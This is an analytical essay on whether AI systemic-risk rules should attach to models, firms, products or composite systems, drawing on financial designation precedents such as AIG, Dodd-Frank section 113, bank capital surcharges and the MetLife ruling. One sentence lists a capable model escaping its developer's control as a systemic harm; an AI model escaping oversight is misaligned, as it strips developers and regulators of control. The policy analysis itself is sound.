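# Choosing the unit of systemic designation: model, provider or deployed AI system

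## What a systemic designation is and what it can attach to

A systemic designation is a legal classification that places extra duties on a few actors because their failure or misuse could harm a whole system. It can take effect automatically, when an actor crosses a threshold set in a statute, or through an authority's decision. Since the 2008 financial crisis, governments have designated large banks and some other financial firms, and the European Union (EU) designates the largest online platforms. The EU and several American states now have comparable rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Their legislators had to choose the unit of designation, which is the thing the law classifies. It could be a trained model, the firm that trains it, the product built on it, or some larger arrangement of models, tools and people. The choice determines which risks a person or firm must assess and reduce,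 and which are left to nobody.

### What a designation adds to ordinary law

Ordinary law already covers much AI misuse. Fraud is a crime no matter who commits it or with what tool, and a firm of any size may owe damages if its carelessness injures someone. Most of this law applies after harm has occurred. A designation adds duties to test, plan and report beforehand.

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model (roughly, one that can serve many different tasks) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. *Article 55*, in activeMind.legal's text, requires them to carry out adversarial testing,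 in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training.

The main reason not to put these duties on everyone is that they take money and attention from both firms and regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state working group, argues that the burden should match the risk and the firm's means to carry it. The usual tool for this is a threshold, a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. One such rule covers American banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that governments have few people who understand frontier AI, meaning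 the most capable systems of the day, and should not spread them thinly.

Risk rises gradually, but the duties attached to a threshold start all at once, so some risk below the threshold is left unassigned. California's legislature accepted this deliberately in its frontier AI law. In the opening findings of AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature said it wished to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

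### Trigger, duty-holder and scope of duty

Discussions of designation often fail to separate three choices. The trigger is the measurable fact that makes the rules apply, such as training compute, revenue or number of users. The duty-holder is the person or firm that must comply. The scope of duty is the conduct and risk that the duties cover.

For some products, the trigger, the duty-holder and the scope all centre on the product itself. A new drug triggers the rules on drugs, its maker applies for approval, and the duties mostly concern that drug. In AI, the three can easily attach to different things. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a statute that would apply to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, but would regulate the developer's risky activities as a whole. Suppose a firm has one model above that line and nine below it. The large model is the trigger and the firm is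 the duty-holder. The scope could cover how the firm vets its staff, guards its research secrets and uses all ten models internally. A rival with nine similar small models and no large one would have no duties under the statute.

California has enacted a narrower version. Its fullest duties fall on a developer that has a model above 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a firm must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which covers its internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and its internal use of the models. The framework still concerns the firm's frontier models, so it would largely exclude the nine smaller ones. In the EU, the model also triggers the duties and its provider holds them, but they include risks from the model's use. The European Commission's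 *Recital 114* states that they apply whether the provider supplies the model alone or inside a product. The labels "model-based" and "entity-based" are therefore of little use unless it is clear which of the three choices they describe.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible triggers by what they measure:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, in money or computation;
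- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- impact, such as the number of commercial users.

Its advice is to start with the purpose of the rule. For example, counting a company's employees is a sensible way to exempt start-ups, but it works poorly for identifying models that help with cyberattacks. Legislators are also limited to criteria that someone can measure, which are often proxies for what matters.

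### The four candidate units

The narrowest unit is the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found about half as many definitions of "AI model" as of "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture needed to run them. Under their definition, any other component of the system counts as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that a firm trains and attaches to an existing model, therefore counts. A system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, does not count, and neither does a database from which the product retrieves facts. A safety filter counts only if someone trained it.

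On the same account, an AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that joins these parts. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps using memory and tools, is a system in this sense.

A criminal case in Shanghai depended on that boundary. In September 2025, a court convicted the makers of AlienChat, a companion app they had built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model, but the court looked at what they had added and adjusted, including the system prompts and how they configured the safety constraints. The case was an ordinary criminal prosecution, not a designation, but it is relevant to the choice of unit because inspecting the model alone would have missed much of what the court held against them.

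The third candidate is the firm, because some dangers are not properties of any model or product. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a foreign state that steals a powerful training method, an employee who sabotages safety-critical systems, and a company that quietly abolishes an internal safeguard. They also imagine a developer with two models, one a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and the other a weaker model that has it. The two models might be alarming together even if neither is alarming by itself, and only the developer is in a position to notice.

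The widest unit is the composite system, which consists of several models, tools, services and users whose joint behaviour no single firm fully controls. Agents make such systems more common. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as able to recruit other AI systems as assistants, start transactions and make payments, with the user setting the goal but not the means. A risk may then arise from how several firms' technologies interact, and appear only once the whole system is running. The composite system is perhaps the most accurate description of where such harm comes from, but it is also the hardest unit to regulate because it has no owner on whom to serve a notice.

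### Who can see what along the chain

Several actors are involved between the first training run and the final effect. A model developer trains the original model. A downstream modifier changes it, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset). An integrator builds an AI system around the result. A deployer uses that system in its own work, and a user gives it instructions or receives its answers. "Provider" is a legal role that can fall to different actors on this list. In EU law, the provider is the actor that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Terms differ between authors. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firms in the middle that adapt a model, and "user" for what EU law calls the deployer.

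| Actor | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results and known failure modes, but little of how customers will use the model | Weights, built-in safeguards, terms of access |
| Downstream modifier | Its own fine-tuning data and its tests of the new version, but seldom the original training | Weights, or an adapter attached to them |
| Integrator | Its own prompts, tools and logs, and the model mainly through its outputs | Prompts, tools, data sources, filters, choice of model |
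| Deployer | The task, the people affected and the cost of a mistake, but often not the faults known upstream | Permissions, spending limits, human review, whether to use the system at all |
| User | Its own requests and the answers | Its own requests |

A single actor seldom has both knowledge of an AI system and control over it. Reed and colleagues conclude that no actor has a complete picture, and that a law which puts the whole burden on one actor makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the supply chain may add its own prompts and can see only those, although the combination shapes what the system does. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a downstream developer that must explain its predictions but cannot probe the upstream models as it would its own. The developer has to build its explanation on explanations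 from others, and the result can get worse with each link in the chain.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a reason for caution about placing the duties on whoever is nearest to the harm. In its game-theoretic model, a general-purpose developer first invests in safety, a specialist then adds to it, and the two share the revenue from the finished product. In the simplest version, each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

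To illustrate the mechanism with numbers, suppose each firm's cost is the square of its contribution, revenue is twice the final safety level, and the firms split revenue evenly. Without regulation, each contributes 0.5, final safety is 1, and the developer earns 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to ensure that final safety reaches 0.9. The developer can contribute nothing and earn 0.9, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist stays in business with a profit of 0.9 − 0.9² = 0.09. The rule has lowered final safety from 1 to 0.9.

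Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both firms avoid this and can leave both better off. Their model is stylised. It treats safety as a single number and assumes strict penalties for any firm that falls short, and no AI regulator currently works under these conditions. But it does show that the choice of which firm holds the duty changes how firms without a duty behave.

Real supply chains are less orderly than a line of five actors. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 actors, nearly all of them organisations. Many firms fill several roles at once. OpenAI, for instance, does research, supplies models and runs a chatbot. A firm can also be upstream of a partner in one deal and downstream of it in another.

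### Two meanings of systemic risk

The word "systemic" has two meanings, and they favour different units of designation. In finance it refers to contagion, in which one institution fails, its creditors take losses, and some of them fail in turn, until the financial system stops working. A bank is systemic in this sense because of its size and connections. In much AI legislation the word refers to capability. One very capable model might cause large-scale harm without any chain of failing institutions, for example by helping somebody build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The AI Act leans towards this second meaning, since it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

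In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the capability reading is too narrow. Their scheme has four levels, from a single widely used model to models embedded in public institutions. At each level, a model with unremarkable capabilities can do systemic damage if enough people depend on it. They accept that a legislator may have good reasons to use a compute threshold to limit the heaviest duties to a few models, such as drawing a clear line or relieving small firms. But they object that the Act builds this practical choice into its definition of systemic risk, which implies that older and smaller models cannot cause systemic harm at all.

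Data from Cen and colleagues suggest that the two readings can single out very different organisations. Google has the most recorded ties, but the chip designer NVIDIA reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream, and the chip manufacturer TSMC ranks as the supplier furthest upstream. The data come from public documents and are densest around large model developers, so the exact order deserves little weight. Still, a supplier whose failure would halt many others may not train any large models, in which case a training-compute trigger would not cover it. A trigger based on the number of users would likewise miss a dangerous unreleased model, which may have no customers.

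### A running example

Later sections compare the rules by applying them to one invented case. Firm A trains a general-purpose model with 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold and half of California's. Firm B fine-tunes it for commercial negotiation with a further 4×10^24 FLOP, or 8 per cent of A's compute. Firm C takes B's version and builds a purchasing agent, with its own prompts, supplier database and payment tool. Three hundred retailers use the agent to order stock, and it deals with sales agents that other firms run on other models.

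Suppose B's fine-tuning has made the model too likely to accept shortage warnings as true. One supplier's agent issues such a warning, all 300 retailers order at once, prices jump, and the sales agents treat the jump as proof of the shortage. Firm A knows its original model but not B's training data. B has tested its version in single negotiations but never in hundreds of them together. C may notice the surge in its logs but cannot inspect the sales agents. Each retailer sees only its own large order, which looks prudent.

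## Finance designates firms, 2008 to 2016

In the purchasing-agent example, each party sees only part of the danger. American financial regulators had a similar problem in 2008 with the insurer American International Group (AIG). After the government rescued AIG, Congress passed a law that lets a committee of regulators designate a whole financial firm, including its subsidiaries. Over the same years, international regulators built a scoring system for the largest banks. These two schemes are the main precedents for designating a firm instead of a product.

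### AIG's near-failure

AIG was one of the world's largest insurers, and state regulators supervised its American insurance subsidiaries separately. Another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, was not an insurer. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a bond or loan defaults. Many of these swaps covered securities backed by American mortgages, and many of the buyers were large banks.

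The contracts obliged AIG to hand over collateral (cash or securities held as a guarantee) if the mortgage securities lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell. Both happened in 2008. AIG's insurance subsidiaries had also been lending out their bonds for cash and investing much of it in mortgage securities, and the borrowers now began returning the bonds and asking for their money back. The parent company could not meet both sets of claims at once. On 16 September 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion.

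No state insurance regulator was responsible for AIG's credit default swaps. The group had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, only because it owned a savings bank, and that agency mostly supervised mortgage lenders. A rule about insurance policies would not have covered the swaps, and a rule about swaps would not have covered the group's bond lending. The two businesses were connected because both could draw on the parent company's cash. The basic argument for designating whole firms is that a firm's businesses can cause each other to fail even if they look unrelated.

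AIG's case also supports a different conclusion, that the problem was one badly regulated activity and that Congress should have regulated swaps wherever they occurred. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress both required many swaps to go through clearing houses and provided for the designation of firms.

### Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act

The Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators with the Treasury Secretary as chair. Large banking groups came under stricter federal standards automatically once their assets passed a fixed line, originally $50 billion. For other financial firms, Congress required a decision on each one. Section 113, which follows the U.S. Code's *Council authority* provisions, gives the Council two possible grounds:

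- **Distress:** "material financial distress" at the firm could threaten the financial stability of the United States.
- **Activities:** the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the firm's activities could pose the same threat.

Under the distress ground, the Council considers how a firm's financial distress would affect others. The activities ground can apply to a financially healthy firm, so it is closer to the capability reading of systemic risk in AI law.

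A designation needs votes from at least two-thirds of the serving members, including the chair. With all ten voting seats filled, that means seven votes. The Council cannot delegate the decision to its staff. The firm must also be "predominantly engaged" in finance. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), the federal judge Rosemary Collyer writes that a firm meets this test if at least 85 per cent of its revenue comes from financial activities or at least 85 per cent of its assets relate to them.

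Section 113 lists ten factors the Council must consider. Four concern the firm's finances: its leverage (how much it borrows relative to its capital), exposures that do not appear on its balance sheet, its assets, and its liabilities, including any reliance on short-term funding. Three concern how much others depend on it: its dealings with other significant financial companies, its importance as a source of credit and liquidity generally, and its importance as a lender to low-income, minority or underserved communities. The other three are the scale and mix of its activities, how far it manages assets that belong to others, and how closely another regulator already supervises it. The Council may add any other "risk-related" factor it considers appropriate.

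In guidance issued in 2012, the Council regrouped the ten factors into six categories with two purposes, a division that later mattered a great deal in court. It used size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over the firm's services) to estimate the damage a firm's distress would cause. It used the other three to estimate how vulnerable the firm was to distress: leverage; liquidity risk and maturity mismatch (for example, borrowing for a week to lend for ten years); and existing regulatory scrutiny.

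Once the Council designates a firm, the Federal Reserve supervises it and must set standards for its capital, borrowing, liquidity, risk management and concentration of exposures. The firm must also report its credit exposures and plan for its own failure. As Collyer notes, the Federal Reserve may add requirements, such as limits on short-term debt or fuller public disclosure.

In the terms used for AI rules, the trigger is the Council's finding, the duty-holder is the firm, and the scope of duty is the financial soundness of the whole group. That scope is wide, but designation under section 113 does not address every harm a financial firm might do, such as publishing a misleading insurance advertisement.

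### The screening thresholds and the four designations

The Council could not study every financial firm in depth, so its 2012 guidance set out a process in three stages. The first was a numerical screen. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Final Rule on Designation of Systemically Important Companies* (2012) describes the structure: a firm moved to the next stage if it had at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and also met at least one of five other thresholds. These were:

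- $30 billion in outstanding credit default swaps that would pay out if the firm itself defaulted;
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities, meaning what the firm owes on contracts whose value depends on other prices;
- $20 billion in outstanding debt;
- a leverage ratio of 15 to 1, comparing total assets with equity;
- short-term debt equal to 10 per cent of total assets.

Suppose a lender has $60 billion in assets, $5 billion in equity, $10 billion in debt and no derivatives. Its leverage is 12 to 1. If $3 billion of the debt is short-term, that is 5 per cent of its assets, and the lender leaves the process. Now suppose it replaces $4 billion of long-term debt with short-term debt. Its size is unchanged, but the ratio rises to almost 12 per cent and the lender moves to the second stage. The screen therefore depends on a firm's funding as well as its size. Because it counts consolidated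 assets, a firm cannot escape it by dividing its assets among subsidiaries.

A firm that passed the screen had to go through two more stages before the Council could designate it as systemic. In the second stage, the Council's staff ranked the remaining firms using mainly public and regulatory information. The Council waited until the third stage to notify a firm that it was under consideration, invite it to submit evidence and offer it a hearing.

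The Council designated four firms in this way: AIG and General Electric Capital Corporation (GE Capital) in July 2013, Prudential Financial that September, and MetLife in December 2014. GE Capital was the lending arm of a group that also built jet engines and turbines, and the Council designated only the lending arm. The other three firms were insurers, although insurance is usually less prone to sudden runs than banking. The Council had removed or lost all four designations by the end of 2018.

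GE Capital shows that a dangerous business may belong to a much larger company, a boundary problem that also exists in AI. The Act has several ways of separating the two. If a designated firm also has non-financial businesses, the Federal Reserve may require it to put its financial activities into an intermediate holding company, a separate company inside the group. If a company has organised itself to evade supervision, the Council can designate its financial activities alone. The Federal Reserve may then supervise an intermediate holding company as though it were a designated firm. "The firm" is therefore also a legal construction, and a regulator may have to decide where it ends.

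### Utilities chosen for their function

The Act has a separate route for designating financial market utilities, the organisations that transfer payments or complete trades between financial firms. One example is a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract so that neither depends directly on the other. If a large clearing house stopped working, thousands of solvent firms might be unable to pay each other.

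Section 804 governs the designation of financial market utilities, and the Council has hearing procedures for both utilities and nonbank companies, according to FSOC's *Interpretive Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations*. In July 2012, a year before the first section 113 designations, the Council designated eight utilities. They included CLS Bank, which settles foreign-exchange trades, the Options Clearing Corporation, and ICE Clear Credit, which clears credit default swaps. Regulation that sent swaps through clearing houses such as ICE Clear Credit reduced the chance of another AIG, but it also concentrated risk in the clearing houses and gave the government a reason to designate them.

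The legal duty-holder is still an organisation, but it is chosen for the function it performs and for what else would stop if it stopped operating. The Act also instructs the Council to identify systemically important "payment, clearing, and settlement activities", which can take place inside many different institutions. In AI, the nearest counterparts to these utilities would be the chip manufacturers and cloud services on which many developers depend.

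### How regulators score the largest banks

The international scheme for banks relies much more on arithmetic. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, designed the method. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks each November.

Five categories each contribute 20 per cent of a bank's score: size, cross-jurisdictional activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. Each category contains one or more indicators. Size has only one, the bank's total exposures. Substitutability covers the assets a bank holds in custody for clients, the payments it processes, the securities it underwrites and the trades it handles. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks:

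indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

The factor of 10,000 expresses the share in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the sample's total exposures at the end of 2024 as €112,282 billion. A bank with about €2,246 billion in exposures has 2 per cent of that total, so it scores 200 for size. If a category has several indicators, its score is their weighted average.

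Suppose this bank also scores 250 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 150 for interconnectedness, 300 for substitutability and 100 for complexity. Its overall score is

(200 + 250 + 150 + 300 + 100) ÷ 5 = 200.

The cut-off for designation is 130, so the bank is globally systemic. Its score places it in one of five "buckets", each with a surcharge on top of the ordinary capital requirement. The bank must meet the surcharge with common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. The Basel Committee publishes the score ranges, and Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports how many banks are in each bucket on the latest list.

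| Bucket | Score | Capital surcharge | Banks on the November 2026 list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The example bank belongs in bucket 1, the lowest. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. If the bank has €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs another €8 billion of equity. If its complexity score then rises from 100 to 250, its overall score becomes 230, which moves it to bucket 2 and raises the surcharge to €12 billion. The bank therefore has a reason to simplify itself as well as to hold more capital.

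The 29 banks on the 2026 list are the same as in 2025. JP Morgan Chase is alone in bucket 4. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and the Japanese group MUFG moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. Walker (2026), in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge therefore rises to 2 per cent and MUFG's falls to 1 per cent. Under the timetable in the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), an increase takes effect in January, fourteen months after the list is published, so BNP Paribas has until January 2028. A decrease applies immediately unless the national authorities delay it.

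The top bucket is empty by design. The Basel Committee explains that if a bank enters it, regulators will add a sixth bucket with a higher surcharge, so that even the largest bank has a reason not to grow further.

Supervisors can use their judgement to place a bank in a different bucket from the one its score implies. In 2013 the Basel Committee found that substitutability had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody, so it capped that category at 500 points. Without the cap, a bank that scores 900 for substitutability and 400 in each of the other four categories would average 500, in bucket 4. The cap lowers its average to 420, which moves it to bucket 3 and reduces its surcharge from 2.5 to 2 per cent.

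The substitutability cap can be criticised because a bank that nobody can replace is close to what people ordinarily mean by a systemic bank. *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* calculates that the cap saved both JP Morgan and Citi from higher requirements, in JP Morgan's case for the tenth year in a row.

National regulators can be stricter. The Federal Reserve calculates a second score that replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding (large, short-lived loans from other institutions and investors), and applies whichever surcharge is higher. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that the gap between the American and Basel surcharges was the widest on record in December 2026, although Federal Reserve reforms could shrink it. Two regulators can therefore agree on the unit, and nearly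 agree on the trigger, but still impose quite different duties.

A bank's score also depends on what other banks do. The example bank's exposures of €2,246 billion gave it a size score of 200 at the end of 2024, but would have given it 339 at the end of 2013, when the sample's total exposures were €66,313 billion. The Basel Committee fixed the cut-off score at the end of 2012. Relative scoring works well for finding the banks that stand out, but if every bank doubled its exposures, every size score would stay the same. An absolute threshold, such as the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, may instead cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper, whether or not they still stand out.

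### What regulators can do with a whole firm

Designating the firm gives regulators powers that would make little sense for a single product, such as consolidated supervision, in which one authority examines a parent company and its subsidiaries together. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provisions let the Federal Reserve act against a designated company and its subsidiaries, except those that take deposits, much as it would against a bank holding company (a company that controls a bank). They also include a procedure for referring matters to a subsidiary's specialist regulator if it already has one. With these powers, a supervisor could have asked AIG what would happen if the swap buyers and the bond borrowers all wanted cash in the same week.

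Equity absorbs losses from any part of a firm's business, including parts the regulator has not understood, so a capital rule does not depend on predicting which product will fail. Global systemically important banks must also meet a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, using equity and long-term debt that the authorities can write down or convert into shares if the bank fails. Investors then bear losses that might otherwise fall on taxpayers.

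The third is planning for orderly failure. A designated firm has to work out which of its services the economy cannot do without, which subsidiaries provide them, and how those services could continue while the rest of the firm closes. The FSB also requires the banks on its list to plan across the whole banking group. Each bank has a crisis management group, in which senior regulators from different countries review the plan. The plan needs to cover the whole banking group because a subsidiary that looks healthy may rely on another for computers, staff or cash.

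Some of this regulation would transfer to AI, and proposals to treat large AI developers like banks draw on it. A supervisor could examine all of a developer's models together, and a failure plan could specify who would keep customers' systems running, or guard the model weights, if the developer went bankrupt. Capital requirements are harder to transfer, because capital can cover financial losses and perhaps compensate some victims, but it cannot reverse the release of a pathogen.

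Designating individual firms also leaves a gap. If 20 investment funds with $40 billion each in assets held the same bonds, none would meet the $50 billion screening threshold. But if they all sold at once, the price might collapse just as it would if a single $800 billion fund had sold. Similarly, none of the 300 retailers in the purchasing-agent example is large enough to designate, and the danger comes from their doing the same thing at the same time. Dodd-Frank partly addressed this gap by letting the Council recommend that the ordinary regulators tighten the rules on a risky activity. But a recommendation is weaker than a designation, because the regulators would still have to act on it.

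### MetLife v. FSOC

MetLife entered the third stage of the Council's review in July 2013. Over the following year, its representatives met the Council's staff 12 times and the firm submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council held a hearing in November 2014 and voted 9 to 1 in December to designate the firm, relying only on the distress ground. MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016.

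MetLife first argued that foreign insurance did not count as financial activity under the statute. More than 30 per cent of its assets were abroad, so this reading would have put it below the 85 per cent threshold. Collyer rejected the argument and ruled that the firm was eligible, but she then found against the Council for three reasons.

The Council had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress. Its 2012 guidance had assigned three of the six categories to that purpose, but in its decision on MetLife the Council assumed distress and used all six to measure the effects. The Council argued that estimating the probability of distress would set too high a standard and suggest a precision it did not have. That concern is reasonable, since financial crises are rare and few people in 2006 would have given AIG a high chance of collapse. But Collyer objected that the Council had promised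 to assess vulnerability, dropped the assessment, and denied making any change. She did not rule that the Act itself requires an estimate of probability.

The Council had also failed to show that MetLife's distress would do serious enough damage. The guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of financial markets severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". The Council mostly added up the amounts that other firms had at stake. For example, it observed that the holders of $30.6 billion in one type of MetLife security "could sustain losses", but it did not estimate how large the losses would be or what the holders would do next.

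The Council also declined to subtract collateral, which MetLife put at $48.7 billion. Suppose MetLife owes a bank $10 billion and the bank holds $9 billion in collateral. The gross exposure is $10 billion, but the bank can lose at most $1 billion if the collateral keeps its value. The Council replied that creditors would sell the collateral, pushing down prices and hurting other holders of the same assets. That could well happen, and something similar happened to mortgage securities in 2008. But the harm would then come from forced sales, and the Council had not estimated their effect either. Collyer concluded that the Council had listed exposures but had not made a prediction.

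Her third reason was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, because it believed the Act did not require it to. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate and necessary" must take cost into account. Section 113 requires the Council to consider any other risk-related factors it deems "appropriate", and Collyer read this the same way. She accepted that cost could be risk-related, because billions of dollars in new expenses might make a firm more likely to fail. The Council objected that nobody could know the cost, since the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers. Collyer answered that the Council had declared cost irrelevant rather than postponing the question.

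This third reason is the most debatable. Congress wrote explicit cost-benefit requirements into other parts of Dodd-Frank but not into section 113, and a word in a catch-all clause is a weak basis for inferring one. Unlike the costs of most regulation, the costs of a designation also depend on standards that another agency writes later. But a regulator that never considers costs cannot know whether a designation does more harm than good.

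Under the three reasons, a body in the Council's position must apply its published criteria, or openly change them and explain why. If its case depends on a firm's distress, it must show how that distress would cause losses at other firms and how those losses would damage the wider economy, with some estimate of their size. It must also weigh the cost to the firm. The law firm Dechert's commentary, *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, predicted that the Council would need rigorous empirical analysis of this kind if the ruling stood.

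Collyer's ruling left open whether MetLife was systemic. She applied the "arbitrary and capricious" test, under which a judge examines an agency's reasoning and does not substitute her own view of the risk. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew criticised the ruling as a reversal of the Council's conclusion about the firm, and an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2016) correctly replied that Collyer had made no finding on that question. She also noted that the Council's focus on interconnectedness would have fitted the activities ground, which it had not used. A better-reasoned decision on the same firm might therefore have survived.

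Designating a firm by individual decision places a heavier burden on regulators than designating it automatically. Regulators don't have to forecast the collapse of a bank that scores 131, because they set the threshold in advance and applied it to every bank. In exchange, they accept that some firms just above the threshold may be harmless. An AI regulator that had to designate developers one by one, under a law like section 113, would face a harder task than the Council did, because the Council could reason from the losses of 2008, whereas some of the catastrophes that AI laws address have never occurred.

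The government announced an appeal on 7 April 2016, but no appeals court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. In December 2019 the Council replaced its 2012 guidance with an activities-based approach (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020).

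## Finance moves between firms and activities, 2016 to 2026

MetLife kept its court victory because the Financial Stability Oversight Council, under a new administration, dropped its appeal in January 2018. By the end of that year, none of the four firms the council had designated under section 113 was still designated. American regulators have since twice changed their stated preference between regulating firms and regulating activities, and in March 2026 they proposed a third change. Meanwhile, regulators in the EU and the UK began to designate outside technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend.

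### How the four firms lost their designations

GE Capital was the first firm to lose its systemic designation, in June 2016, after three years. Before the financial crisis it had been one of the largest American issuers of commercial paper, short-term debt that companies usually repay by issuing more. That market froze in 2008, and GE Capital needed federal guarantees to keep borrowing. In April 2015 its parent, General Electric, announced it would sell most of the business and keep mainly the financing for its own products. Wells Fargo bought a large commercial lending operation, Goldman Sachs took over the deposits of GE Capital's online bank, and Blackstone and Wells Fargo bought much of the property portfolio. General Electric turned its consumer credit-card arm into an independent company, Synchrony.

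The Council then rescinded the designation, reasoning that GE Capital had more than halved its total assets, moved away from short-term funding and cut its ties to large financial institutions. The firm also no longer owned an American bank or lent to American consumers and small businesses. These changes correspond closely to the factors in section 113, so supporters of designation could call the case a success because the designation was costly and the firm removed the features that had led to it. General Electric also had other motives, since many of its shareholders wanted an industrial company without a large lender.

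Most of the loans remained outstanding after GE Capital sold them. Those that went to Wells Fargo came under bank supervision and were funded partly by insured deposits, which are less prone to runs than commercial paper. That probably made the system safer. The property that went to Blackstone, an investment firm, came under much lighter supervision. Similarly, AIG's 2010 sale of its foreign life insurer ALICO to MetLife moved business from one future designee to another.

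The Council removed AIG's designation in September 2017, by six votes to three. AIG was much smaller than in 2008 and had wound down most of the derivatives that nearly destroyed it. The Council removed Prudential's designation in October 2018, although the insurer's total assets had grown since it was designated. The Council had changed its analysis, and now judged that other firms had too little at stake in Prudential, and that policyholders were too unlikely to withdraw their money all at once, for the insurer's distress to threaten the country's financial stability.

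The Council has designated no nonbank firm since MetLife in December 2014, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a committee of federal inspectors general, found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation. Other committees continued to monitor the financial system, and the inspectors general found no failure to carry out section 113. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

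### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

The Council changed its guidance on how it intends to use the Dodd-Frank Act over this period, but the Act itself did not change. Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) that the revisions have followed changes of administration. ("SIFI" means systemically important financial institution.) One complaint about the original 2012 guidance was that it distorted competition, because a designated insurer's rivals could keep selling the same products without the extra costs.

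The 2019 guidance put activities before firms. The Council would look for products or practices that might endanger the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them, and it would consider designating a firm only if that failed. In November 2023 the Council removed this priority and two tests it had added after the MetLife ruling. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring all three.

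| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the Council starts | With activities | No fixed order | With activities |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designating a firm | Yes | No | Yes, including effects on growth and economic security |
| Estimate of how likely the firm is to get into distress | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | Severe damage to the broader economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity | Severe damage to the broader economy |

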